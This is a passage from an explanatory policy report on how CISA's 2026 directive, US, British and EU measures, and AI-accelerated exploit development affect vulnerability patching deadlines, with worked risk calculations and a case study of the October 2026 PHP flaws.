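If CISA adds the flaw to the catalog, the limit is still three days, but the agency must also check for an intrusion. If the flaw stays unlisted and the agency takes the server off the internet, the limit becomes 60 days. The agency can then safely delay a patch that fails in testing, but nobody can buy a permit online while the server is offline.

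Once the flaw is in the catalog, the agency must patch it within three days and check for an intrusion, even if it has taken the server offline. Attackers are already using the flaw by then, and one may have got in before the agency disconnected the server or may already be elsewhere on its network.

### When AI makes an attack automatable

Some exploits work only if a skilled person adapts them to each target. If a coding agent learns to do that reliably, the answer to the third question changes from no to yes. The effect is visible in the table's eight pairs of rows, six of which get a shorter deadline:

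- Two kinds of unlisted flaw on unexposed systems go from the next upgrade to 60 days.
- Unlisted flaws on exposed systems go from 60 days to 14 if they give partial control, and from 14 days to 3 if they give total control.
- Listed flaws go from 14 days to 3 if they give partial control of an exposed system, or total control of an unexposed one. The second kind also requires an intrusion check.

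The deadlines for the other two pairs don't change. A listed flaw that gives partial control of an unexposed system still has a 14-day deadline, and one that gives total control of an exposed system already has the shortest deadline.

This is a sensible way to build AI progress into a rule, because CISA can tighten deadlines without issuing a new directive. But it works only if CISA keeps its assessments up to date. An assessment from 2024 may assume that a person has to do something an AI agent can now do alone. RAND's retest suggests that some older assessments need to be reviewed.

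Agencies could be overwhelmed if AI led to many more flaws being classed as automatable. CISA tried its scheme at one large civilian agency, counting each flaw on each system as a separate case. Nextgov/FCW's *CISA directive revamps how agencies prioritize vulnerable systems* (2026) reports that 1% of those cases had a three-day deadline, while more than 60% could wait for the next upgrade. But a flaw may wait that long only if attackers can't automate its exploitation. If an agency had 100,000 cases and AI made all of them automatable, at least 60,000 that could have waited for an upgrade would instead be due within 60 days, an average of 1,000 a day. That is unlikely, since CERT/CC's definition requires the automation to be reliable, but even a partial change could undo much of the relief the new rule gives agencies.

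### Checking for an intruder

Patching doesn't remove an intruder who is already inside, so CISA's guidance includes a timetable for the intrusion check, which Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk* sets out. It starts when CISA adds the flaw to the catalog:

1. Within 2 hours, the agency works out whether the flaw requires a check and which systems it might affect.
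2. Within 24 hours, it collects evidence, installs the available patches and begins to contain any intrusion.
3. Between 24 and 48 hours, it looks for signs of unauthorised access or stolen data.
4. By 72 hours, it produces a report and decides whether to investigate further.

The agency has to collect evidence of a break-in before it patches. Some traces of an attack exist only in a computer's working memory and disappear when it loses power, so a technician who updates and restarts the server first may destroy the only proof. Collecting the evidence delays an urgent patch.

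IANS Research's *Prep for CISA's New Patch Requirements and Timelines* (2026) says the directive is vague about what counts as forensic triage. IANS, a security advisory firm, expects most agencies to search their logs for known traces of the attack. Such a search is quick but can miss an intruder who left different traces. The check also requires skills that the people who install updates may not have.

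### How quickly organisations patch

Verizon's *2026 Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of how break-ins happen, contains the most useful evidence on whether agencies can meet the new deadlines. CyberScoop quotes its findings on more than 13,000 organisations, which fully fixed only 26% of their KEV flaws in 2025, down from 38% the year before. The median time to fully patch a flaw rose from 32 days to 43.

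That median is about 14 times the directive's shortest deadline, so patching within three days is far from normal practice, even for flaws that attackers were known to be using. The figures don't show how close federal agencies were to meeting that deadline, because most of these organisations were probably not federal agencies.

AI attacks probably don't explain the decline, because the data predates the surge in AI-assisted searches for vulnerabilities (Help Net Security, *Verizon DBIR*, 2026). CyberScoop quotes a simpler explanation, that organisations often have too many flaws and not enough time. Saeed Abbasi of Qualys, the security company that supplied Verizon with more than a billion records of repairs, writes in *Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026) that defenders are working harder than ever and still falling behind.

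If that is right, telling agencies to patch everything faster would achieve little. The directive's better idea is to make them choose which flaws to patch first. But the KEV catalog already gave organisations a short list of priorities, and they left about three-quarters of its flaws at least partly unfixed, so a better list may not be enough either.

The slow repairs contributed to breaches. Verizon's *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) reports that 31% of breaches began with an attacker exploiting a vulnerability. This was the most common way in, overtaking stolen passwords and other credentials for the first time in the study's 19 years. Even perfect patching would not prevent the other 69%, including breaches that begin with a stolen password.

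### The PHP flaws of October 2026

PHP is a programming language that runs more than 70% of the world's websites, by some estimates. In the third week of October 2026, the public learned of two flaws in it that let an attacker run commands on a web server without logging in. On 21 October, CISA urged everyone to patch immediately, though it had not yet seen anyone exploit the flaws (gHale, 2026, *Patch PHP Vulnerabilities Now*).

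Dozens of governments and businesses took websites offline. The expected wave of attacks didn't come for several days, and experts began to play down the danger because nobody had produced a working exploit. On 23 October, the security company Palo Alto Networks linked a break-in at a European government agency to the flaws, but it withdrew the claim two days later. Alspach (2026) reported in *5 Latest Updates On PHP2Shell Exploitation* that a researcher then recorded several successful attacks on decoy servers over the weekend.

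CISA added both flaws to the KEV catalog on the evening of Monday 26 October and gave agencies until Thursday to patch them. Greig (2026) reported in *CISA warns of PHP bug exploitation attempts* that CISA wouldn't describe the attacks or say whether there were any victims. CISA counts failed attempts as active exploitation, so a listing doesn't prove that anyone has broken in.

The case shows why the directive has deadlines for flaws that aren't yet in the catalog. Experts had found ways to exploit the PHP flaws by Sunday 25 October, so an agency that waited for the listing and patched on Thursday had an exposure window of four days, while one that followed CISA's advice on 21 October had none. Under the full table, an agency has 3 days to patch an exposed server with an unlisted flaw that gives total control if the attack is automatable, and 14 days if it isn't. In the first few days, with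 no working exploit, CISA might reasonably have judged the attack automatable or not. That judgment no longer affected the deadline once CISA listed the flaws.

Some of the warnings looked exaggerated at the time. *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026) reports that the security community came under more scrutiny because the threats it had warned about were slow to appear. That seems a little harsh, since nobody knew on Wednesday that working exploits would take until the weekend, and agencies that used the delay to patch were safer for it. Still, organisations that took their websites down lost several days of service when nobody could yet carry out the attack, and if this happens often, people may start to ignore CISA's warnings.

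By 27 October, organisations had patched more than 10 million of the 42 million PHP services on the internet, according to the security company Censys. Patching about 24% in six days is fast by Verizon's figures, but roughly 32 million services were still unpatched.

Many organisations also didn't know which of their products contained PHP. On the day CISA listed the flaws, Cisco was still investigating several of its products, and Oracle added another product to its list of affected software. An agency can't patch a product until its maker knows that the product is affected and releases an update, but the three-day deadline applies even if no update is available.

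CISA set different deadlines for other flaws it listed that week. According to Lee (2026) in *Weekly Security Brief*, CISA added flaws in Cisco firewalls and the programming platform GitLab on Thursday 29 October, with a deadline of Sunday. A day earlier, it had added a flaw in VMware's server software with a 14-day deadline.

### Full compliance and cloud suppliers

Agencies had until August to update their patching procedures. CISA was already setting three-day deadlines in October, but agencies don't have to follow the full table until 7 December 2026. By then they also need a way to identify and label every system that outsiders can reach, because they can't use the table without knowing which systems are exposed.

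Knowing which systems are exposed may be the hardest part for an agency with decades of accumulated equipment. IANS says many agencies had blocked the internet addresses that CISA uses to scan their systems from outside, and CISA told them to unblock those addresses immediately. Agencies that don't report their exposed systems automatically must send CISA a list every seven days, so a newly exposed server's three-day deadline could pass before CISA learned that the server existed.

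The December date also applies to companies that sell cloud services to the government. FedRAMP (2026), the federal programme that certifies those services, had planned to make its new patching rules compulsory in June 2027, with a grace period until January 2028. After CISA issued the directive, FedRAMP brought the start forward to 7 December 2026. Suppliers that aren't ready by then can keep their certification until 7 March 2027 if they follow a corrective plan, but they lose it after that date if they still aren't ready.

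FedRAMP is stricter than CISA about automation. Suppliers must assume that attackers can automate an exploit unless they have evidence to the contrary. Under this assumption, CISA's table wouldn't let a supplier leave any flaw until the next upgrade, and a three-day deadline would apply to four of the eight remaining combinations, compared with one of the eight for attacks that can't be automated. The assumption is a reasonable precaution while AI is improving quickly, because it prevents outdated assessments from giving suppliers too much time.

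FedRAMP offsets some of that strictness by accepting mitigations. A supplier may not need to fully repair a flaw if it changes the system so that attackers can no longer reach the flaw from the internet or automate the attack. A supplier can also miss a deadline for a KEV flaw if it has a valid technical reason.

### Costs of fast patching

A patch changes working software and sometimes breaks it. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. That update wasn't a patch for a vulnerability, but it shows the risk of updating every machine at once. Organisations usually guard against this by trying an update on a few machines first and watching for problems, but a three-day limit leaves little time for that.

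Whether waiting to install an update is worthwhile depends mostly on how likely an attack is. In an invented example, a break-in costs an agency $1 million and a failed update costs $200,000. An update fails 2% of the time if the agency installs it on day 3, and 0.5% of the time if the agency tests it until day 14. The extra testing saves an average of $3,000, which is 1.5% of $200,000.

Suppose that attempts to exploit the flaw come once every 20 days on average, as in the earlier bank and town council example. Patching on day 14 instead of day 3 raises the chance of a break-in from 14% to 50% and adds about $364,000 to the expected loss, so the agency should patch quickly. If attempts come only once every 20 years on average, the same delay adds about $1,500, so the agency should finish testing before it patches. The directive sets different deadlines for roughly this reason.

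Staff also lose weekends because, as IANS points out, the deadlines count calendar days, including holidays. If CISA lists a flaw on a Monday or Tuesday, an agency has three working days after that to patch it. It has two after a Wednesday listing and one after a Thursday or Friday listing, for an average of two. The October deadline for the Cisco and GitLab flaws fell on a Sunday, and the 14-day deadline for the VMware flaw fell on 11 November, a federal holiday. A large department can keep people on call, but a small agency with two system administrators may have to rely on the same two people every time.

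Much of the government's data is on computers that contractors run. The directive doesn't bind contractors directly, but *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026), a legal alert from the firm Wiley, says agencies have to review their contracts to make sure contractors' systems comply. Contractors will presumably charge more for weekend cover. Agencies remain responsible for meeting the deadline, even for cloud services that FedRAMP has certified. IANS calls this "unusually onerous" and thinks it undercuts much of the purpose of certification. The complaint is fair about the paperwork, but if contractors' systems were exempt, attackers could reach the same government data through them. In October, Nextgov/FCW reported that the FBI had removed an Accenture contractor after a missed patch led to a breach.

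Some old systems can't be patched at all. Experts worried in October that millions of websites were running versions of PHP so old that their owners probably couldn't update them. CISA advised taking such systems offline, and said a web application firewall, which screens a website's traffic, might give some protection for a while. An agency whose benefits system depends on an old version would have to choose between closing a public service and relying on a partial defence. Replacing the system is the lasting solution, but it can take years and the directive provides no money for it.

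### What deferral saves

Agencies can recover some of this time by deferring low-risk flaws. If an agency has 100,000 cases, can defer 60% of them and spends an average of ten minutes on each, it saves 10,000 hours, or about five people's work for a year. The saving may be much smaller, because one automatic update can fix a flaw on thousands of machines. But the agency also avoids many small risks of outages, and its staff have more time for the 1% of cases that are due in three days.

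Deferral applies only to flaws outside the KEV catalog, for which the 2021 rule set no deadline. It therefore saves time mainly for agencies whose own policies had required quick repairs to every flaw with a high severity score.

Letting agencies defer flaws on systems that outsiders can't reach, including flaws that would give total control, also carries a risk that grows as AI improves. An attacker who gets in another way, perhaps with a stolen password, can reach those systems from inside. AISI tests this situation on simulated networks, and the best models now get through them. CISA's rule reduces the risk by giving a deferred flaw a deadline of 60 days once attackers can automate the attack, and at most 14 days once CISA adds it to the catalog. But somebody has to notice the change first, and CISA may never have a reason to list a flaw that an intruder uses quietly on one agency's internal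 network.

### Is three days unworkable?

IANS calls the deadlines "unusually aggressive" and shorter than those of most mature companies. Verizon's median of 43 days seems to support this view. Butera disagreed in a call with reporters, saying agencies should be able to meet the three-day limit. He said CISA had decided against a 24-hour limit because three days was fast and still achievable.

CISA's best evidence is that only 1% of cases at its test agency were due in three days. If only one case in a hundred is that urgent, an agency's speed on the other 99 is a poor guide to whether it can patch the urgent one in time. But CISA tested only one agency, which was large. The 1% is also an average, and urgent cases can arrive together, because a flaw in software as common as PHP can affect hundreds of an agency's servers on the same day. AI may also increase the number of urgent flaws. CISA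 listed eight in four days at the end of October.

An agency that can't patch in time may still be able to comply. The patching company Action1 reads the rule as letting agencies either fix or mitigate the highest-risk flaws within three days (Petrunov, 2026, *CISA BOD 26-04*). One mitigation, disconnecting a server, takes minutes if somebody knows where the server is. Three days is therefore probably workable for an agency with a good inventory and automatic updates, but probably unrealistic for one that is still finding out what it owns. Direct evidence is not yet available because the full timetable has not started. The 2021 rule had no penalties, which is a reason to check actual repair times in 2027 rather than assume that agencies will meet a legal deadline.

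### Is three days too slow?

Petrunov makes the opposite criticism, that 72 hours may be too long. His company sells software for faster patching, so it has a commercial interest in the argument, but Google's discovery of an automated system for turning patches into exploits supports his view.

How much three days costs depends on how often attacks come. The table below gives the chance of at least one break-in, calculated in the same way as before:

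| Time unpatched after an exploit appears | One attempt every 20 days | One attempt every 2 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 5% | 39% |
| 3 days | 14% | 78% |
| 14 days | 50% | over 99% |
| 43 days | 88% | over 99% |

When attacks are infrequent, cutting patching time from 43 days to three removes most of the risk, and cutting it from three days to one removes a smaller amount. When attacks come every two days, an agency that takes three days to patch will probably suffer a break-in, and patching in one day halves the risk. These figures assume that an exploit exists when the flaw is announced. The exploit for the PHP flaws took several days to appear, so an agency that patched within three days of the announcement would not have been exposed to it.

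Petrunov is therefore right about popular targets with a working exploit, but a compulsory 24-hour limit is probably not the best response. Agencies would have almost no time to test updates and would miss the deadline more often. Disconnecting or shielding an exposed system within hours and then patching it within three days gives much of the same protection, provided the agency can temporarily do without the system.

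In the most serious cases, CISA's guidance already comes close to what Petrunov wants. It recommends installing available patches within 24 hours for listed flaws that require an intrusion check, although the legal limit is three days. FedRAMP likewise reminds cloud suppliers that the deadlines are maximums and that they should act much faster.

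## Patching outside the US federal government

CISA's three-day deadline applies to federal civilian agencies and, through contracts, to some of their suppliers. Dental practices, village schools and hotels don't have to follow it, and a novice with a coding agent can attack any of them. To speed up repairs in such places, the United States coordinates the handling of flaws, Britain mostly gives advice, and the European Union puts legal duties on software makers.

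### Organisations that fall behind

Many companies depend on old software, have few security staff and struggle to install patches quickly. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) calls them "trailing-edge organizations" and cites a British government survey in which 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40% used two-factor authentication, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year. The 32% figure may make patching look worse than it is, because a café whose laptops update automatically may never have written a policy. Businesses that use custom software, such as a hotel's booking system, can't rely on automatic updates.

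Much of this neglect was a reasonable bet. Companies tend to spend heavily on security only after a breach, which suggests their managers hadn't expected an attack or had thought it would do little damage. Companies also rarely have to pay for the harm to customers whose card numbers leak, so they spend less on preventing leaks than those customers would like.

Companies that delayed patching usually avoided being hacked because skilled attackers were scarce. An attack took a person's time at many steps, people with the right skills could often earn a comfortable living at a software company, and the police arrested some of those who chose crime. There were far more vulnerable companies than criminals could attack, so they picked the ones likely to pay the most.

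AI makes less attractive victims worth attacking. Suppose an attack on a small hotel takes a day and has a one-in-ten chance of earning $1,000, so it is worth $100 on average. An attacker who values a day's work at $300 will leave the hotel alone. If an AI agent can do the work for $10, he will attack, even though the hotel's defences are no worse. A large bank was worth attacking at either price, so cheaper attacks add less to its risk. The autumn 2026 campaign that mostly targeted online stores, at about $4 an attempt, fits this argument well.

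Because AI also speeds up the writing of exploits, Murphy and Stone conclude that a company that merely catches up with today's best defenders will still be too slow.

Defenders can use AI too, but the benefits depend on how much they already do. Murphy and Stone draw on a 2019 paper by Garfinkel and Dafoe, who found that extra investment by both sides tends to help attackers when investment is low and defenders when it is high. A simple model shows why. A system has 100 flaws, each side finds some of them independently, and the defender fixes every flaw it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws he has found and the defender hasn't:

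| Attacker finds | Defender finds and fixes | Flaws the attacker can use |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 10% | 9 |
| 20% | 20% | 16 |
| 80% | 80% | 16 |
| 90% | 90% | 9 |
| 90% | 10% | 81 |

A company like Google can hope to reach the fourth row. A hotel that changes nothing while attackers improve ends up in the fifth.

Murphy and Stone expected a dramatic increase in attacks in the near future, but it was slow to appear. Martin (2026), in *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, reported in late September that software makers had issued patches at record rates since June, without a comparable rise in attacks. The NCSC warned of a "marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks two months later. Organisations that fall behind on patching may therefore have had a few extra months to catch up, although they also had more patches to install.

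### An American clearinghouse for flaws

In section 2(d) of Executive Order 14409, President Trump gave the Treasury 30 days to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse with AI companies and infrastructure operators that volunteered. The administration launched it in mid-July under the name Gold Eagle. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* quotes an official as saying it would keep people from duplicating work on the same flaws and check that reported flaws were real. Government and industry engineers would then decide which to fix first and work on the repairs.

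Without coordination, three banks that scan the same free payment software in one week and find the same flaw would each send a separate report to the volunteer who maintains it, and a fourth bank that uses the software would hear nothing. If Gold Eagle works as planned, the volunteer would receive one checked report, perhaps with a draft repair, and all four banks would learn about the patch as soon as it is ready.

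Reports arrive through VINCE, a system that CERT/CC runs at Carnegie Mellon University. Software sorts and ranks them, and CERT/CC can then arrange coordinated disclosure, which gives the software's maker time to fix a flaw before the public learns of it. Katie Moussouris, who runs the security firm Luta Security, doubts that CERT/CC has enough analysts. In Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026), she also points out that researchers around the world will keep scanning whatever they like, regardless of what the clearinghouse does. Dan Lorenc, head of the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people who find a flaw to go first to whoever maintains the software.

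Experts were more hopeful about Gold Eagle's role in spreading news of patches. The government knows a good deal about which industries spies and criminals are targeting, so it could tell a water company, for example, which flaw to fix first or how to reduce the risk on a machine it can't patch. For organisations with few security staff, this may be more useful than finding more flaws.

It is too early to say whether Gold Eagle works. The White House (2026) announced at the launch that the programme had already begun to take in and rank flaws, but that does not measure its effect. A month later, Cybersecurity Dive reported that the programme's value was still unclear. Moussouris urged the government to establish a baseline immediately, because otherwise nobody would know whether the programme had helped. A good baseline would be the time from a flaw's discovery to the day most users have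 installed the patch.

Companies also have legal reasons to hesitate to take part. A cybersecurity lawyer warned that reporting flaws to Gold Eagle could expose a bank to regulators or lawsuits (Pape, 2026, *The catch in Trump's new bank cybersecurity hub*). The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 gives companies some protection from liability when they share information about threats. An official told reporters in July that the clearinghouse would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress let the law lapse in September. Congress passed a stopgap, but it keeps the protections in place only until 11 December (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). Few company lawyers will recommend joining a long-term scheme while its legal protection is extended only a few months at a time. Banks, utilities and other industries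 want the protections to last until 2035.

A central store of unpatched flaws is also an obvious target, because an attacker who broke into VINCE could learn of flaws in many products without attacking each maker separately. Officials said they were building a way to distribute the information without leaks, but as the clearinghouse receives more reports of serious flaws, an attacker would gain more by breaking into it.

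Others object to the Treasury's leading role. Alex Stamos, security chief at the software firm Corridor, argues that Congress gave this work to CISA and that the government should rebuild CISA's staff and partnerships instead. The Treasury has some claim to the job because large banks were among the first users of Mythos, but it lacks CERT/CC's decades of experience working with researchers and software makers. CISA is helping to run the clearinghouse, which partly solves the problem.

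Taxpayers pay for Gold Eagle's central system, and companies that join contribute engineers and accept the legal risk. A small hospital pays nothing to receive a warning but still has to find somebody to act on it. The Federal Register text of the order also directs CISA to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including advanced AI models where appropriate, but provides no new money for this. The order mentions federal grants only when it directs officials to look for funds for people developing AI that detects flaws, although the capacity to repair them is scarcer. Moussouris wrote on Luta Security's website that "vulnerabilities don't resolve just because someone has identified them".

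### The burden on volunteer maintainers

Companies often don't document the volunteer-written open-source code they build into their products. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* cites the 2021 flaw in Log4j, a free tool for recording what a program does. CISA and private companies took months to find and fix the affected software.

AI has greatly increased the number of reports that such volunteers receive. ENISA (2026), the EU's cybersecurity agency, says that curl, a widely used open-source program for transferring data, closed its scheme for reporting flaws in January because its maintainers couldn't cope with the volume and noise. A large platform that pays people for reporting flaws also paused new submissions to its open-source programme. Even well-staffed organisations saw a surge. One told ENISA that its count of confirmed flaws rose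 from about 80 in the first quarter of 2025 to nearly 500 in the same quarter of 2026, and then to about 500 a day once it used the newest AI tools.

The quality of AI-written reports has since improved, which ENISA heard from industry and Lorenc also observed. This is good for security but may be worse for the volunteer. Suppose a maintainer gets 20 reports a week, needs 15 minutes to reject a bad one and 4 hours to fix a real flaw:

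- If 2 of the 20 are real, the week's work is 4.5 hours of rejections and 8 hours of repairs, or 12.5 hours.
- If 12 are real, it is 2 hours of rejections and 48 hours of repairs, or 50 hours.

A clearinghouse that only removed bad reports would save more than a third of the work in the first case and 4% in the second. Volunteers would benefit much more if each report came with a tested patch or a paid engineer. Maintainers would still need time to check that a finished patch doesn't introduce another flaw, and ENISA expects this checking to become a bottleneck.

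Volunteers can also stop doing this work, as curl's maintainers did when they ended its reporting scheme. The companies that use the code then have to find and repair flaws themselves, or remain vulnerable. Private groups have begun to share the work through the Linux Foundation's Akrites project, IBM and Red Hat's Lightwell, and Chainguard's Athena. It is still unclear how these will fit together with Gold Eagle, and maintainers who have to answer four coordinators instead of one may not see their workload fall much.

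### British advice

Britain's NCSC has relied mainly on persuasion. In May 2026 its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, published *Preparing for a ‘vulnerability patch wave’*, which attributes the coming wave to technical debt, the backlog of faults that builds up when organisations put quick gains ahead of sturdy products. Skilled people can use AI to find those faults quickly and in large numbers. Computer Weekly quoted Whitehouse's prediction of a "forced correction" across open-source and commercial software, with a rush of patches for users.

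The Record's *British cyber agency warns of looming 'patch wave'* reports that the agency advised starting with internet-facing systems, automating updates where possible, and getting used to patching more often. The record number of patches released by September suggests the warning was right.

On the day of the warning, the NCSC also reissued its vulnerability management guidance, which has "update by default" among its five principles, SQ Magazine reported. Under this policy, an organisation installs every update unless someone has a reason to refuse it, so a forgotten update is still installed. An earlier edition made the organisation's leaders responsible for any refusal, according to The Stack's *NCSC vuln management guide details why to update by default*. This is sensible because a technician can't decide how much a day's closure would cost a hospital.

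Updating by default causes more interruptions, and the organisations ENISA consulted expect more frequent patches to disrupt services more often. If each update has a 0.5% chance of causing an outage, an office that installs 100 a year would average one outage every two years, and one that installs 600 would average three a year. A clinic with only one server has nowhere to test updates first. ENISA thinks some critical services may have to let software install patches without human approval because their committees approve them too slowly. But it warns that this could break systems, and it wants people to keep overseeing automated security tools.

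An update policy can't help with zero-days. In March the security company Mandiant said that exploits were appearing an average of seven days before patches, and ENISA expects more such cases. So on 1 December the NCSC put reducing internet exposure first in its advice. According to KBY Technologies, the NCSC suggested moving many systems behind a virtual private network or a login service, and replacing or disconnecting any exposed system that staff can't scan, patch or monitor. New Zealand's NCSC gives similar advice, especially for administrators' login pages, old systems and industrial equipment.

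Disconnecting systems from the internet can greatly reduce the risk of a break-in, including through flaws that nobody has discovered yet. Suppose a council has 40 systems on the internet, each with a 2% chance of a break-in during the year. The chance of at least one break-in is 1 − 0.98⁴⁰, or about 55%. If only 10 systems need to be public and the council disconnects the rest, the chance falls to about 18%. If the council puts the other 30 behind a private network instead, the network equipment becomes the weak point. The NCSC first issued its update-by-default guidance shortly after attackers had exploited flaws in Connect Secure, a product for this kind of remote access.

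Reducing exposure makes public services less convenient. Residents can't pay a parking fine on a site that only council staff can reach, so public-facing systems have to stay exposed and need the fastest patching. A hospital may own a scanner that works well but runs on software its maker no longer updates. The hospital can isolate the scanner from the rest of its network, which ENISA recommends for old systems, but doctors may then have to carry images between departments on a disk. Replacing the scanner would be safer but far more expensive.

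Advice leaves all these costs with the organisation that receives it. In November, the NCSC's *Cyber chief* blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed and called for urgent investment. A bank can increase its budget in response, but a school usually can't. The NCSC also thinks it possible, "perhaps likely", that the latest models could compromise some British company networks, particularly those that don't meet its basic standards, which mostly belong to organisations that didn't act on earlier advice.

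### Duties on software makers in the European Union

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, places much of the work of patching on manufacturers. It covers most software and connected devices sold in the EU, including those from foreign companies. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any flaw in their products that they know attackers are exploiting. From 11 December 2027, they must also supply security updates.

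Under the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, a manufacturer that learns criminals are using a flaw in its product must send an early warning to ENISA and a national response team within 24 hours, and a fuller notice within 72 hours. It must also tell affected users about the flaw and any steps they can take. Once it finishes a patch, it has 14 days to submit a final report. The Act sets no fixed deadline for the patch itself. From December 2027 manufacturers must fix flaws "without delay", which is open to interpretation.

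The reporting duty is most useful when an exploit comes before the patch, because users who hear about it can disconnect the router or watch it closely. But a collection of unpatched flaws that attackers are already exploiting is as attractive a target as Gold Eagle's database. National teams may delay passing on a report for security reasons, which limits how many people hold the details but also means some defenders learn of the flaw later.

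Officials may not keep up either. ENISA warns that compulsory reporting under several laws will sharply increase the number of reports just as AI increases the number of attacks, and that several large incidents at once could exceed a country's capacity to respond. The Act's central reporting platform wasn't yet working when ENISA published its paper in July. In November 2025, the European Commission had proposed building on that platform so that a single report of an incident could satisfy several EU laws. This would reduce companies' paperwork, but officials would still have to read the reports.

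The duty to supply updates should do more for organisations that fall behind on patching. Manufacturers will have to provide free security updates for at least five years, or for the product's expected life if that is shorter. Products that people normally keep for longer need longer support, and sellers must state the date support ends at the time of purchase. Where suitable, products must install security updates automatically unless the user turns this off. A hotel with no technician could then get a patch even if nobody there knew it was needed.

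The Act does much less for people who own older devices. Manufacturers must report exploited flaws in products they sold before December 2027, but they generally don't have to supply updates for them. An owner of a camera from 2023 could therefore learn that criminals are breaking into it and have no remedy except to unplug it. Support for newer products also eventually ends while the device still works. Well-off users can buy a replacement, but a charity with 50 donated laptops may keep using them. ENISA expects AI to make unsupported products more dangerous, because it helps attackers understand old code faster.

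Hospitals benefit only partly. The Act covers their routers and office software but excludes medical devices, which have separate EU rules.

Manufacturers will probably pass much of the cost of updates on to buyers through higher prices. That seems fairer than leaving each buyer to deal with a manufacturer's mistakes, and it gives manufacturers a reason to avoid them. ENISA fears that small manufacturers won't be able to afford the AI tools that larger competitors use to test their products. The maximum fine for breaking the Act's main rules is €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. Small firms are exempt from fines for missing the 24-hour warning deadline, but they still have to report.

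Volunteers who publish code without a commercial purpose fall outside the Act. Foundations that support open-source software used in business have lighter duties and face no fines. A manufacturer that finds a flaw in an open-source component must tell its maintainer and share any fix it writes. Volunteers should therefore receive more flaw reports and patches from companies that have long used their work for free, but the companies don't have to pay them for reading either.

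### Patching deadlines for private companies

Some governments already require private companies to patch. Standards that federal regulators approved for the US power grid require companies to check for new security patches to their important control systems at least every 35 days. Companies then have another 35 days to install each relevant patch or write a plan to reduce the risk. The whole process can take ten weeks, which was cautious when exploits took a long time to write but looks slow after the PaperCut attacks of 2026.

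The EU has a looser rule for cloud providers, online marketplaces and some other digital businesses. Regulations under NIS2, its main law on the security of essential services, require them to install patches within a "reasonable time". They may skip a patch if it would do more harm than good, provided they record why. In Britain, companies that want the government's Cyber Essentials certificate must install important security updates within 14 days. The certificate is voluntary, but some public contracts require it.

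The objections to CISA's deadline, that hurried updates break things and that a patch may not exist yet, also apply to private companies. The grid and NIS2 rules already make some allowance for these problems, and ENISA says that faster patching has to stay within the limits of the systems that essential services run on.

A patching deadline for every business would be harder to defend. The British figures suggest that many firms would at first be unable to meet even a two-week deadline, and fining a family hotel wouldn't give it the technical staff to comply. Its owner might pay a consultant to write a patching policy that nobody followed, or stop reporting hacks for fear of punishment. Inspectors would also have millions of businesses to check, so most businesses could ignore the rule without being caught.

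Governments could reach many of those businesses through their suppliers. A web-hosting company that updates its servers in three days protects every shop hosted on them, and it has the staff and test machines that the shops lack. ENISA expects old equipment to push more small and medium-sized organisations towards cloud services. The shops would pay for faster patching through their monthly fees. They would also depend more on a few large companies, and one faulty update at such a company could take thousands of shops offline at once.
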